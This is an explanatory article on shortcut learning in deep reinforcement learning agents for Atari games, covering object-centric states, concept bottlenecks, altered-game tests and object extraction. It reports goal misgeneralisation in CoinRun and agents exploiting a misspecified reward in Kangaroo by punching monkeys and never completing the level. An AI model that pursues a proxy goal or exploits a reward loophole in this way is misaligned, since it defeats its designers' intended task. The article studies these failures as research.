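# Object-centric states and relational concepts as a remedy for shortcut learning in deep reinforcement learning

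## What are shortcuts, object-centric states and relational concepts?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to choose the actions. It is most often tested on a collection of Atari 2600 video games, where the network usually receives the screen image and little else. Such networks reach high scores, but some rely on a cue that merely accompanies success during training, and they fail when the cue no longer accompanies success. One proposed remedy converts the image into a list of the objects on the screen, then into quantities such as the distance between two of them, and bases the decision on this readable description.

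### Reinforcement learning in one frame of Pong

Pong is a table tennis video game with two paddles and a ball. The learning program, or agent, moves the right-hand paddle, and its opponent, controlled by the game's own code, moves the left-hand one. The state is the situation on the screen at a given moment. At each step, the agent picks an action (up, down or stay), the game advances, and the agent receives a reward of +1 if the ball has just passed the opponent, −1 if it has just passed the agent, and 0 otherwise, as happens on nearly every step. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

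Since rewards arrive late, the agent has to care about more than the next one. The return adds up all future rewards and shrinks each according to its distance:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, set the discount factor γ at 0.99 and put the time from the start of a point to its reward at about 60 steps. A point the agent will win is therefore worth about 0.99⁶⁰, or 0.55, when play begins. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, but the return does not specify which parts of the screen the policy should use.

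An Atari screen is a colour image 210 pixels high and 160 wide. The standard preparation, which Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) describe in *OCAtari*, shrinks each image to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacks the last four, because a single image does not show which way a ball is moving. A convolutional network, which passes small pattern detectors across the image, turns the resulting 28,224 numbers into action probabilities. This is a pixel agent, meaning that it has no separate step for finding objects such as a ball or a paddle.

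Many of the experiments train their agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between collecting experience with the current policy and adjusting the network to make actions that turned out better than expected more likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 10 or 20 per cent, in one round, because larger changes often ruin the policy.

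Raw scores mean little across games, so researchers rescale them. The human-normalised score is

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Random play therefore gets 0 per cent and a reference human 100. In the Pong results of Delfosse and colleagues, random play scores −20.7, the human 14.6 and the pixel agent 16.4. The agent is 37.1 points above random play and the human 35.3, which gives the agent 105 per cent. In Boxing, the reference human scores only 4.3 points and random play 0.1, so a pixel agent with 90.3 points gets more than 2,100 per cent. One such game can dominate an average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) therefore averages only the middle half of the results. It also uses expert players as the human reference, so its percentages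 are not comparable with those above.

### Shortcuts, wrong goals and wrong rewards

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network learns to classify by location, so it does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the shapes swap places. Shape, size and location all solve the training pictures, so researchers cannot determine which one the network uses by testing it only on more pictures of the same kind.

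In a game, a shortcut is a cue that predicts good actions in the training environment but does not make them good. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can watch the paddle instead of the ball. Geirhos and colleagues also apply the word to loopholes in a reward function. The narrower sense is more useful here because loopholes need a different remedy.

In a more purposeful-looking kind of failure, called goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its skill but appears to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the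 agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. Their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation requires that reward in the new environment is low and that a model of goal-directed agents predicts the behaviour better than a model of policies without goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) adds that this can happen even when training includes situations that distinguish the two goals. If those situations are rare, a policy with the wrong goal is still close to optimal on average.

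Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use a stricter definition, which requires an agent to keep its skills while pursuing the wrong goal. One of their agents had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When paired with a partner that took a wrong order, it followed faithfully and accumulated negative reward, which counts as goal misgeneralisation. When its view was turned upside down, it just got stuck, which does not count because it had lost its ability to act competently. Delfosse and colleagues call their Pong agents' reliance on the opponent's paddle a goal misalignment, but "shortcut" is the safer word, because it is unclear whether an agent that plays no better than chance once that paddle is hidden has kept any skill with which to pursue another goal.

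A misspecified reward is a different fault, in which the reward itself favors the wrong behavior. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the way yields more points in total, so agents learn to stay on the bottom floor and punch. One agent that Delfosse and colleagues trained averaged about 2,777 points this way, against 3,035 for the human reference, without completing the level. The CoinRun agent earns nothing by running past the coin, so training on levels with the coin in other places can correct it. Further training in Kangaroo only rewards more punching, and a better description of the screen will not help either, so fixing the behavior requires changing the reward.

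### The same frame as pixels, objects and relations

An object-centric state describes the scene as a set of objects with properties. In *OCAtari*, Delfosse and colleagues record each object's category, position, size and colour, and add properties such as orientation where a game needs them. A Pong frame contains three moving objects and two score displays. The table shows a possible state for such a frame, leaving out the score displays and colours. The coordinates are invented; they mark the centre of each object, and y is measured downwards from the top of the screen.

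| Object | x | y | x one step earlier | y one step earlier | Width | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's paddle | 140 | 120 | 140 | 120 | 4 | 16 |
| Opponent's paddle | 16 | 94 | 16 | 92 | 4 | 16 |
| Ball | 100 | 96 | 96 | 94 | 2 | 4 |

The table replaces the 28,224 grey values with 18 numbers and three names. It leaves out some information because *OCAtari* counts only small things that the agent can interact with as objects. Omitting the walls in Pong does no harm, but the maze in Ms. Pac-Man is also omitted, and the game is hard to play without it. The object extractor is the component that produces such a table from the image or from the game's memory.

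A relational concept is a readable quantity that a function computes from one or more of these objects. For this frame, four of them would be:

- vertical distance from the agent's paddle to the ball: 96 − 120 = −24, so the ball is 24 pixels higher;
- vertical distance from the agent's paddle to the opponent's: 94 − 120 = −26;
- velocity of the ball: 4 pixels right and 2 down per step;
- height at which the ball will reach the agent's paddle: 40 pixels away at 4 per step makes 10 steps, so 96 + 10 × 2 = 116.

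The choice of concepts affects which action a policy takes. The agent's paddle covers heights 112 to 128 and the ball will arrive at 116, so the right action is to stay. A policy given only the first concept would move up. The first two concepts have almost the same value. As long as the opponent keeps tracking the ball, a policy can use either and score equally well, so the shortcut remains available even after pixels are converted into objects and relations.

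Describing the world this way is older than deep learning. Sašo Džeroski, Luc De Raedt and Kurt Driessens proposed relational reinforcement learning in 2001. Their agent learned to stack toy blocks from logical facts of the form "block a is on block b", so that what it learned could carry over to other blocks and other numbers of blocks. In 2008 Carlos Diuk and colleagues introduced object-oriented Markov decision processes, which, according to Blüml and colleagues, broke the state down into the attributes of objects and the relations between them. (A Markov decision process is the usual formal model of a reinforcement learning problem, made up of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next.) Agents that learned from pixels later made such descriptions seem unnecessary, since one network design could learn many games without anyone specifying what the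 objects were. Recent work describes states in terms of objects again, but still uses neural networks for at least part of the task.

### Concept bottlenecks and distillation

The design that carries these descriptions into a modern network comes from image classification. In a concept bottleneck, as Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) set it out in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, one function g turns the input x into a short list of named concepts c, and a second function f predicts the output y from those concepts alone:

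$$x \xrightarrow{\;g\;} c \xrightarrow{\;f\;} y, \qquad \hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

One of their models graded knee x-rays for arthritis through ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Another identified 200 bird species through 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The x-ray models were about as accurate as an ordinary network. The best bird model had an error rate of 20 per cent, slightly higher than the 17.5 per cent of its ordinary counterpart.

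Because f takes only the concepts as input, a person can overwrite one and see how the answer changes. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten x-ray concepts with a radiologist's values, the typical error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. But a concept's name can be misleading. In one x-ray model, training put so much weight on the final grade that the concept values drifted away from what their labels meant, and substituting the true values made the model's predictions slightly worse.

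Game-playing agents need an extra step. SCoBots, an agent by Delfosse and colleagues, extracts the objects, computes relations between them with hand-written functions, and chooses an action from the results. If another neural network makes that choice, people can read its inputs but not how it chooses. Distillation addresses this problem. While the trained network plays, a program records the concept values and the action chosen for them, and a simpler model learns to imitate those choices. Here the simpler model is usually a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests. In one state of the game Skiing, the tree that Delfosse and colleagues obtained steers right because the signed horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag exceeds 15 pixels. Since the tree is only an imitation, how closely it plays like the original network needs to be measured.

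### Two claims in one remedy

Papers on this approach tend to give two reasons for it. An agent that works from objects and relations should be robust, meaning that it keeps playing well when irrelevant features of the game change. It should also be inspectable, meaning that a person can read why it acts as it does. An agent can have either property without the other. A decision tree that moves the paddle according to the opponent's position is readable but will still fail when the opponent behaves differently. A large network might learn a robust policy from object coordinates without anyone understanding how it decides.

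Koh and colleagues trained bird classifiers on images in which each species had its own type of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 63 per cent of the birds wrong and the bottleneck models 48 to 50 per cent, so the bottleneck models were more robust but still misidentified about half the birds. Koh and colleagues attribute the advantage to the fact that many species share a concept such as wing colour, so the concept appears against many backgrounds and is less strongly associated with any one of them. They do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help. In Pong, the position of the opponent's paddle is also a concept, and an agent can use it as a shortcut.

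The claims of robustness and inspectability therefore need different evidence. The natural way to test robustness is a zero-shot test, which runs a trained agent on a changed version of its game, called a task variation, without further training. The most informative variations are simplifications, which people find no harder than the original, because a drop in score is then hard to attribute to difficulty. To test inspectability, a person has to read the policy and learn something true about how the agent behaves, ideally finding a shortcut nobody knew about. If that person deletes the concept behind the shortcut and the agent then copes with the changed game, the result bears on both claims. But the person is partly responsible for that result, so it cannot count as evidence that object-centric states prevent shortcuts by themselves.

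## Why do pixel agents learn shortcuts, and how is that shown?

The shortcut in Pong is available because the opponent's paddle follows the ball with only a slight delay. Delfosse and colleagues let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle in every tenth frame. The Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line, was 0.996. The Kendall coefficient, which depends only on how the values are ordered, was 0.964. Ignoring ties, this means that in about 98 of every 100 pairs of recorded frames, the frame with the higher ball also had the higher paddle.

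These figures describe a one-sided game, because a random player loses nearly every point. A good player sometimes hits a shot that the opponent cannot reach, and the opponent's paddle then stops tracking the ball, but by that time the agent has won the point. While the ball is coming towards the agent and the agent still has to decide where to position its paddle, the opponent keeps following the ball. The correlation therefore probably holds at the moments that matter for learning.

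### Two rules with the same reward

Suppose one agent moves its paddle towards the ball whenever their centres are more than 8 pixels apart vertically, and otherwise keeps it still. A second agent follows the same rule, but tracks the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The heights in this table are invented, and are measured down from the top of the screen.

| Situation | Agent's paddle | Ball | Opponent's paddle | Follow the ball | Follow the opponent |
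|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal play | 120 | 96 | 94 | up | up |
| Normal play | 100 | 140 | 137 | down | down |
| Normal play | 100 | 104 | 103 | stay | stay |
| Normal play | 100 | 109 | 107 | down | stay |
| Opponent stands still | 100 | 150 | 94 | down | stay |

The first three rows give the same action under either rule. In the fourth, the actions differ, but both agents win the point and collect the same return. The agent's paddle covers heights 92 to 108 and the ball covers 107 to 111, so the ball hits the paddle even if the agent stays. (Staying may even be better, since shots off the outermost three pixels of the paddle are the steep ones that beat the opponent.) Following the opponent loses the point only in the last row, which never occurs in ordinary Pong, so comparing returns gives a learning algorithm no signal that favors following the ball.

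It will not necessarily pick one of the two, either. Consider a very small agent that chooses between up and down with the probability

$$P(\text{up}) = \sigma(w_b d_b + w_o d_o), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $d_b$ is the number of pixels by which the ball is above the agent's paddle, $d_o$ is the same for the opponent's paddle, and the two weights start at zero, so the agent begins by tossing a coin. In the first row of the table, $d_b$ is 24 and $d_o$ is 26. The agent happens to go up and later wins the point. The simplest algorithm in the family to which PPO belongs then adjusts each weight by

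$$\Delta w = \eta \, A \, \bigl(1 - P(\text{up})\bigr) \, d$$

where η sets the size of the steps and A measures how much better than expected things turned out. With η at 0.001 and A at 0.5, the ball's weight rises by 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 24 = 0.006 and the opponent's by 0.0065. Both signals get credit for the win, and the opponent gets slightly more of it.

In the real game, the ball flickers. If it is missing from every second frame and the agent treats a missing ball as a distance of zero, the ball's weight grows about half as fast, by 0.003 per frame on average. If the opponent is then stopped at height 94 while the agent's paddle is at 120 and the ball is at 150, the ball contributes 0.003 × (−30) = −0.09 and the opponent 0.0065 × 26 = +0.169. The total is positive, so the agent favours going up, away from the ball, an error no one could have predicted from its record of won points.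 Without the flicker, the total would be −0.011, and the agent would barely favour the right direction.

Delfosse and colleagues propose that their agents preferred the paddle because of the flicker. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it by training an agent on Pong without flicker. Standard Atari preprocessing keeps the brighter value of each pixel from two successive frames, which should hide much of the flicker from a pixel agent. The paddle also covers eight times as much of the screen as the ball, an advantage that this preprocessing does not remove.

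Work on image classification suggests that such advantages matter a good deal. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2024), Katherine Hermann and colleagues built artificial data with two features and varied separately how well each feature predicted the answer and how easily a network could extract it. Networks with even one hidden layer leaned towards the feature that was easier to extract, at the expense of the one that predicted better, while linear models showed little of this bias. In Pong, the opponent's paddle is at little disadvantage because it predicts nearly as well as the ball does.

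### Hiding the opponent, and stopping it

Delfosse and colleagues found the shortcut by reading a decision tree they had distilled from one of their object-based agents. The agent chose its moves from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The shortcut was not apparent from the scores, since agents of this type averaged 17.2 points, more than the human reference.

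They then made the opponent invisible but left its play unchanged. The tree-based agents and the pixel agents, all trained on ordinary Pong, fell to the level of random play. So did pixel agents trained with the deep Q-network algorithm (DQN), which estimates the return of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. In a second variation, the opponent stayed visible but stood still after returning the ball until the agent hit it back.

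Blüml and colleagues ran the stopped-opponent test on six algorithms. Three of these, C51, M-DQN and i-DQN, are refinements of DQN. IMPALA runs many copies of the game in parallel and corrects for the slightly outdated policy each copy uses. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, so scores run from −21 to 21.

| Player | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stops |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
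| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| People in the study | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random play | −20.6 | −20.6 |

Five of the six agents play much worse against an opponent that has become easier to beat. They still do a little better than random play, and about as well as the people in the study, who were beginners with 15 minutes of practice. The comparison with people therefore concerns whether performance rises or falls when the opponent changes, and does not show that people play Pong better than the agents do after the change.

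IMPALA's result shows that the collapse is not inevitable, although its agent was also one of the weaker players of ordinary Pong. Blüml and colleagues credit its training method for its general resilience, but IMPALA also has a more elaborate network, and the effects of the two are hard to separate. According to the main text of their paper, all the other agents used a simpler network, but an appendix lists an IMPALA-style network for PPO. If the appendix is right, the network alone cannot explain IMPALA's resilience, because PPO lost 33 points.

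### Why importance maps gave false comfort

Importance maps, a popular tool for checking what a pixel agent attends to, can fail to reveal a shortcut. They colour each part of the screen according to how strongly it affects the network's output. Delfosse and colleagues made such maps for PPO and DQN agents playing ordinary Pong, and the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. An agent without a shortcut could also use all three, since it needs the ball and its own paddle to return a shot, and the opponent's position to aim away from the opponent. Yet these agents could not return the ball once the opponent was invisible.

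The agent with two weights shows how this can happen. The obvious measure of an input's importance is its weight, and after the first update the weights were 0.006 for the ball and 0.0065 for the opponent. A map would accurately highlight the two about equally, since both affect the action. But it would not reveal that the agent uses the opponent's height to estimate the ball's height, because an agent that watched the opponent to aim past it could have the same map.

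Delfosse and colleagues say their results cast doubt on both the faithfulness and the granularity of such maps. A map is unfaithful if it highlights things the network does not use, and too coarse if it highlights the right things without showing what the network does with them. The Pong tests show that the maps are too coarse to expose this shortcut, but not whether they are also unfaithful. So anyone who wants to know which cue an agent depends on has to change the game and observe how the agent responds.

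### Failing at something easier

Researchers had tested agents on modified games before, but mostly on harder ones, so the results were difficult to interpret. In the game Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross ten lanes of traffic. Doubling the speed of the cars would lower the score of almost any player, even one who understands the game perfectly. But a player who has learned to cross without touching a car should do at least as well when the cars are stopped.

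Blüml and colleagues built their collection of altered games, HackAtari, around this asymmetry. They could not rewrite the rules because the Atari games' source code is proprietary, so their program edits the console's working memory while the game runs. To stop the opponent in Pong, they located the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the speed is positive, meaning the ball is heading for the agent, the program overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value, which freezes the paddle. The collection contains more than 200 variations of over 30 games, and the edits add almost nothing to the running time.

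Some variations change only the look of a game. In Boxing, the agent's boxer turns red, and in Space Invaders, the protective shields shift sideways by one or three pixels, a change people often miss. Others change how the game works. In Frostbite, the player jumps between drifting ice floes, and the variation lines the floes up and holds them still. In Kangaroo, the variation removes the monkeys and the coconuts they throw, so the way to the top floor is free of danger.

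The test covered 32 variations of 17 games. Every agent had trained only on the originals, for 200 million frames, and played 30 episodes of each variation without further training. Apart from PPO, the pixel agents came ready-trained from public collections, so the collapse in Pong is not a quirk of networks trained in Darmstadt. To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues calculated the performance change

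$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}|}$$

where M is the player's score, R is the score of random play, and "old" and "new" stand for the original game and the variation. A change of −100 per cent means that the player has sunk to the level of random play. In Pong with the stopped opponent, PPO's margin over random play shrinks from 38.6 points to 5.6, a change of −85 per cent. For IMPALA the figure is −10 per cent.

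Blüml and colleagues tested whether the variations really are simplifications by having people play them. They recruited participants online for 15 games, with one variation of each. Each participant practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes with their scores counted, and then played its variation for 15 minutes. Participants earned £7 and a bonus of up to £3 for high scores. According to an appendix, 160 people finished and 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical problems. The main text gives 128 in one place and 134 in another. Either way, only about nine people played each game.

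People improved on 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 games, and the other algorithms generally lost more. The table gives average scores before and after the change for seven of the games.

| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars stopped | 17.7 → 35.8 | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite, floes aligned and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
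| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Bankheist, two extra police cars | 269 → 242 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

The last two rows are the exceptions among the human results. In Bankheist, the player robs banks and flees from the police. The variation replaces two of the banks with police cars that constantly chase the player, but it also gives a larger reward for each robbery, so whether it is easier depends on how well the player escapes. People did about 5 per cent worse by the formula above, and every pixel agent scored zero.

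In Ms. Pac-Man, people did about 37 per cent worse in the new maze, while the agents' performance fell by between 67 and 98 per cent. Blüml and colleagues suggest that people were tired, since most people's scores had begun to slip before the maze changed. They also suggest that people had settled on a safe route through the first maze that did not exist in the second. If so, people had made a milder version of the agents' mistake.

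Blüml and colleagues nevertheless count all 15 variations as simplifications. Ms. Pac-Man fails their own criterion, that people should do no worse, and Bankheist may not meet it. Bowling is a problem for a different reason. The formula gives a loss of 57 per cent even though IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62, because the score for random play rose more, from 63 to 90. Without these three games, IMPALA loses more than half its performance on 7 of 12, which is a smaller share than 10 of 15 but still a poor result on games that people found easier.

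The human study has some weaknesses. Everyone played the original first, so part of the improvement may be practice. The consent form mentioned only unknown changes, but people read on the Freeway instruction page that all the cars had stopped, and the agents got no such notice. In Boxing, people scored below random play in both versions, so their slight improvement is meaningless. In Asterix, random play earns about nine times as many points in the variation as in the original, so much of the huge human gain there must come from more generous scoring.

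None of this casts doubt on the large effects. Fifteen minutes of extra practice is unlikely to multiply a Frostbite score by five, and stationary cars are obviously easier to avoid. For small changes such as the one in Space Invaders, nine people are too few to show an improvement, but their results make a large loss unlikely.

### Shortcut or unfamiliar picture?

The human results rule out the explanation that the agents failed because the games became harder. Blüml and colleagues go further and conclude that the agents consistently learn shortcuts. This does not follow immediately, because a network can also fail on an image simply because it is unlike its training images. Training shaped the network's pattern detectors on one set of images and did not determine how they would respond to others. Such a network might have tracked the ball properly in ordinary Pong and still produce nonsense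 when the left side of the screen is suddenly empty.

In Boxing, the unfamiliar image alone seems to explain the agents' failure. All six algorithms scored between 77 and 99 in the original game, but between −7 and −1 when their boxer was red. Most of these agents see only shades of grey, so the new colour changes the boxer's brightness, and they may have lost track of it. That would be a failure of perception, whereas the Pong agents followed the wrong thing, although one could also call brightness a shortcut for recognising the boxer. Agents that receive a list of objects instead of pixels are hardly affected by recolouring, which supports the perceptual explanation, but they also do badly when the gameplay changes.

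Freeway is more puzzling. HackAtari has two variations in which all the cars stand still, one with the cars stopped at the edge and one with them stopped in other positions. PPO scores 39 points in the edge version, compared with 31 in the original game, but only 7.6 in the other version. IMPALA shows the opposite pattern, with 11 points in the edge version and 35 in the other. The policies seem to depend on particular arrangements of cars, and the two networks fail on different ones. A simple shortcut, such as timing steps by the movement of the cars, should cause failure in both versions.

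In Kangaroo and Seaquest, a third explanation is that the change removed the agents' source of points. The Kangaroo agents had learned to earn points by punching monkeys, and the variation removes the monkeys. Seaquest rewards a submarine both for shooting enemies and for rescuing divers. With the enemies removed, people scored 12,192 points, presumably by rescuing divers, while PPO and IMPALA scored nothing. The agents had evidently never learned to rescue divers, perhaps because shooting earned enough points. This is a serious limitation that ordinary scores don't reveal, but it is different from following the wrong cue.

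The evidence for a shortcut is much stronger in Pong. The tree-based agent's shortcut can be read directly from its tree, which compares the two paddles. Delfosse and colleagues also trained an agent without the opponent among its inputs, and it played well whether or not the opponent was visible, so an agent can play well without information about the opponent. For pixel agents, stopping the opponent is a better test than hiding it, because the paddles and ball look the same as before and only their combination is unfamiliar.

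Even so, a low score cannot distinguish a pixel agent that relies on the opponent's position from one that is merely confused, but the position of the agent's paddle could. If the agent relies on the opponent, its paddle should come to rest near the height at which the opponent has stopped. If it is merely confused, there is no reason to expect its paddle at that height in particular.

The disagreement is partly about the definition of a shortcut. Under the broad definition that Geirhos and colleagues use, nearly all of these failures count. A narrower definition requires that someone can name the misleading cue. This is the one that matters for a remedy, because people can only remove a cue they have identified. Under the narrower definition, the evidence for a shortcut is very good in Pong and incomplete in most of the other games.

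### Rewriting the games

Memory edits can change only what the console stores in memory, and mostly they switch things off. To avoid this limit, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rewrote more than 45 games from scratch in JAX, a library that compiles Python code to run on graphics processors. Because the rules are ordinary source code, a researcher can move the ladders in Kangaroo (their positions are not in the console's memory), make the agent lose points for punching, or turn a bonus into a penalty. Stopping the opponent in Pong takes one extra argument when starting the game.

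The rewritten games also run fast, with thousands of copies in parallel on one processor. With pixel input, the 15 games in the test set reach at least a million steps per second, compared with 360,000 for the fastest version of the original emulator. A PPO agent takes an average of 32 minutes to train for 100 million steps from pixels and 8 minutes from object lists. A researcher who suspects a shortcut can therefore train an agent, alter the game and check for the shortcut within a morning.

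A copy of a game is evidence about Atari agents only if it resembles the original. Delfosse and colleagues had one language model extract each game's rules from manuals and documentation, and a second compare the code with those rules. People then checked the results and played the two versions side by side. In Frostbite, the second model flagged a rule in the code that no manual described. Reversing an ice floe's direction normally removes a block from the player's igloo, but the code removed none once the igloo was complete. A person tried this in the original game and found the same behavior.

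The copies are not exact. An agent trained on the original cannot simply switch to the rewritten version, because even small differences in timing disrupt its play. Delfosse and colleagues claim only that agents learn the two versions in a similar way, reach final scores of the same order of magnitude, and develop the same bad habits in games such as Kangaroo.

For the robustness test, they trained PPO agents on the 15 unmodified games for 10 million steps each, then ran them on the modified games without further training. Performance fell for most combinations of game and modification, and rarely improved. On several games, pixel agents broke down when the sprites, the small images that represent the objects, were swapped but the gameplay stayed the same. So the pattern from HackAtari reappears in separately written code, though many of the same people wrote it.

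This result is weaker evidence of shortcuts than the earlier one, because there was no human study and not all of the available modifications make a game easier. One multiplies the fuel consumption in Gravitar by five, and others punish the agent for shooting, which changes what a good policy is. Delfosse and colleagues warn that some modifications alter the objective or the difficulty, and they recommend reporting the different kinds separately. They also cite the absolute size of the score changes as a sign of consistent collapse, but a large absolute change could be either a rise or a fall in score.

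*JAXtari* may prove valuable for testing whether agents rely on shortcuts, because it makes the complete state of a game available between any two steps. A researcher can take a single frame of Pong, move the opponent's paddle by 30 pixels, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the agent's action changes. Repeating this over thousands of frames would measure how far a pixel agent relies on that paddle. A second test could shift an irrelevant object, such as the score display, by the same distance. If the agent reacted much more to the paddle's shift than to the display's, the unfamiliarity of the altered image could not fully explain the reaction.

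## How are objects extracted from pixels, and how accurate must the extraction be?

Nearly all the object-based agents described so far got their object lists from the game's memory and never processed an image. This is convenient for studying how an agent uses objects, but it only works in games whose internals are accessible. Elsewhere, as in robotics, a program has to find the objects in the image, and it will sometimes miss them, misplace them or mix them up.

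### Reading positions from memory

An Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, some of which store the objects' positions. To find these bytes, Delfosse and colleagues first gave *OCAtari* a simple visual extractor, which works because Atari programmers used few colours. In Pong, the opponent's paddle has the same colour as the score display but appears only within the playing field, so colour and location together identify it. People, random policies and trained networks then played each game while the extractor recorded the objects, and the researchers looked for bytes that correlated with the objects' properties. They also changed individual bytes and watched how the screen changed.

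Each game encodes positions in its own way, so even when the right bytes are known, someone has to write the decoding for each game by hand. In Kangaroo, part of the player's height is stored as a category, and in Riverraid some positions have to be rebuilt from a reference point and offsets in a grid. Once the decoding is written, extraction takes a few simple operations and runs about 50 times as fast as filtering by colour.

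Delfosse and colleagues checked the memory extractor against the visual one, and counted an object as correctly found if the two methods placed its centre within 5 pixels. The F1 score combines precision P, the share of reported objects that are real, with recall R, the share of real objects that are reported:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

On seven games, memory reading averaged 93.9 out of 100. SPACE and SPOC, two methods that learn to find objects in images, averaged 31.5 and 77.3. Some of the memory reader's shortfall comes from the way the comparison was scored. The ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man blink, and the memory reader is marked wrong when it reports a ghost that is briefly invisible.

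Agents that use the memory reader therefore have information that pixel agents lack. This also weakens one explanation of the Pong shortcut, that agents rely on the opponent's paddle rather than the ball because the ball flickers. The agent whose decision tree revealed the shortcut got its objects from memory, where the ball should have a position even in frames that do not show it. If so, flicker cannot explain why that agent relied on the paddle, though it may still matter for pixel agents.

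### Rebuilding the image from parts

A network can learn to find objects without labels if its task is to redraw the image piece by piece. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *SPACE*, lay a grid over the image and let each cell account for at most one nearby object. For every cell, an encoder network produces four variables:

- presence: whether there is an object at all;
- position: the size of the object's box and its location relative to the cell;
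- depth: which object is in front where two overlap;
- appearance: a list of numbers from which a decoder can draw the object and its outline.

The decoder draws every object marked as present, puts each drawing in its box, and lays them over a background that another part of the model assembles from a few segments. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\bigl[\log p(x \mid z)\bigr] + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr)$$

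where x is the image and z stands for all the variables. The first term is large when the redrawn image differs from the original. The second is large when the variables stray from prior expectations, for example about how many cells contain an object and how big the boxes are. These expectations matter a great deal. If the expected box is too small, the model may split one large object among several boxes, and if it is too large, the model may overlook small objects.

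Small objects are a problem for any method that learns by reconstructing the image. The ball in Pong covers about 8 of the screen's 33,600 pixels, so a model that leaves it out still gets 99.98 per cent of the image right. In the *OCAtari* comparison, SPACE's F1 score is 87.5 on Space Invaders but only 10.7 on Pong.

*Boosting Object Representation Learning via Motion and Object Continuity* (Delfosse, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) adds two training signals that use the order of the frames. One of these, the motion loss, first finds the regions that move, which on Atari only requires subtracting a fixed background image from each frame. It then pushes SPACE's presence and position variables towards those regions, so a ball that barely affects the redrawing error still produces a strong training signal.

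The continuity loss concerns appearance. It compares every object i in one frame with every object j in the next:

$$\mathcal{L}^{OC} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \lambda_{ij}\, S(o_t^i, o_{t+1}^j), \qquad \lambda_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\beta & \text{if } j \text{ is both nearest and most similar to } i\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

S is the cosine similarity of the two appearance vectors. Suppose β is 5, the ball's vectors in two successive frames have a similarity of 0.9, and the ball's and a paddle's vectors have a similarity of 0.4. The first pair contributes −4.5 to the total and the second +0.4. Training lowers the total by making the ball's vectors more similar to each other and less similar to the paddle's, which later helps a program tell the two objects apart. A weight that changes during training balances finding objects against describing them.

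On eight Atari games, the two signals together raised SPACE's average F-score from 38 to 85 per cent. The method suits Atari well because most relevant objects move and the background often stands still. When the camera moves, the whole image changes from frame to frame, and subtraction alone is not enough to find the moving objects.

### Slots that compete for the image

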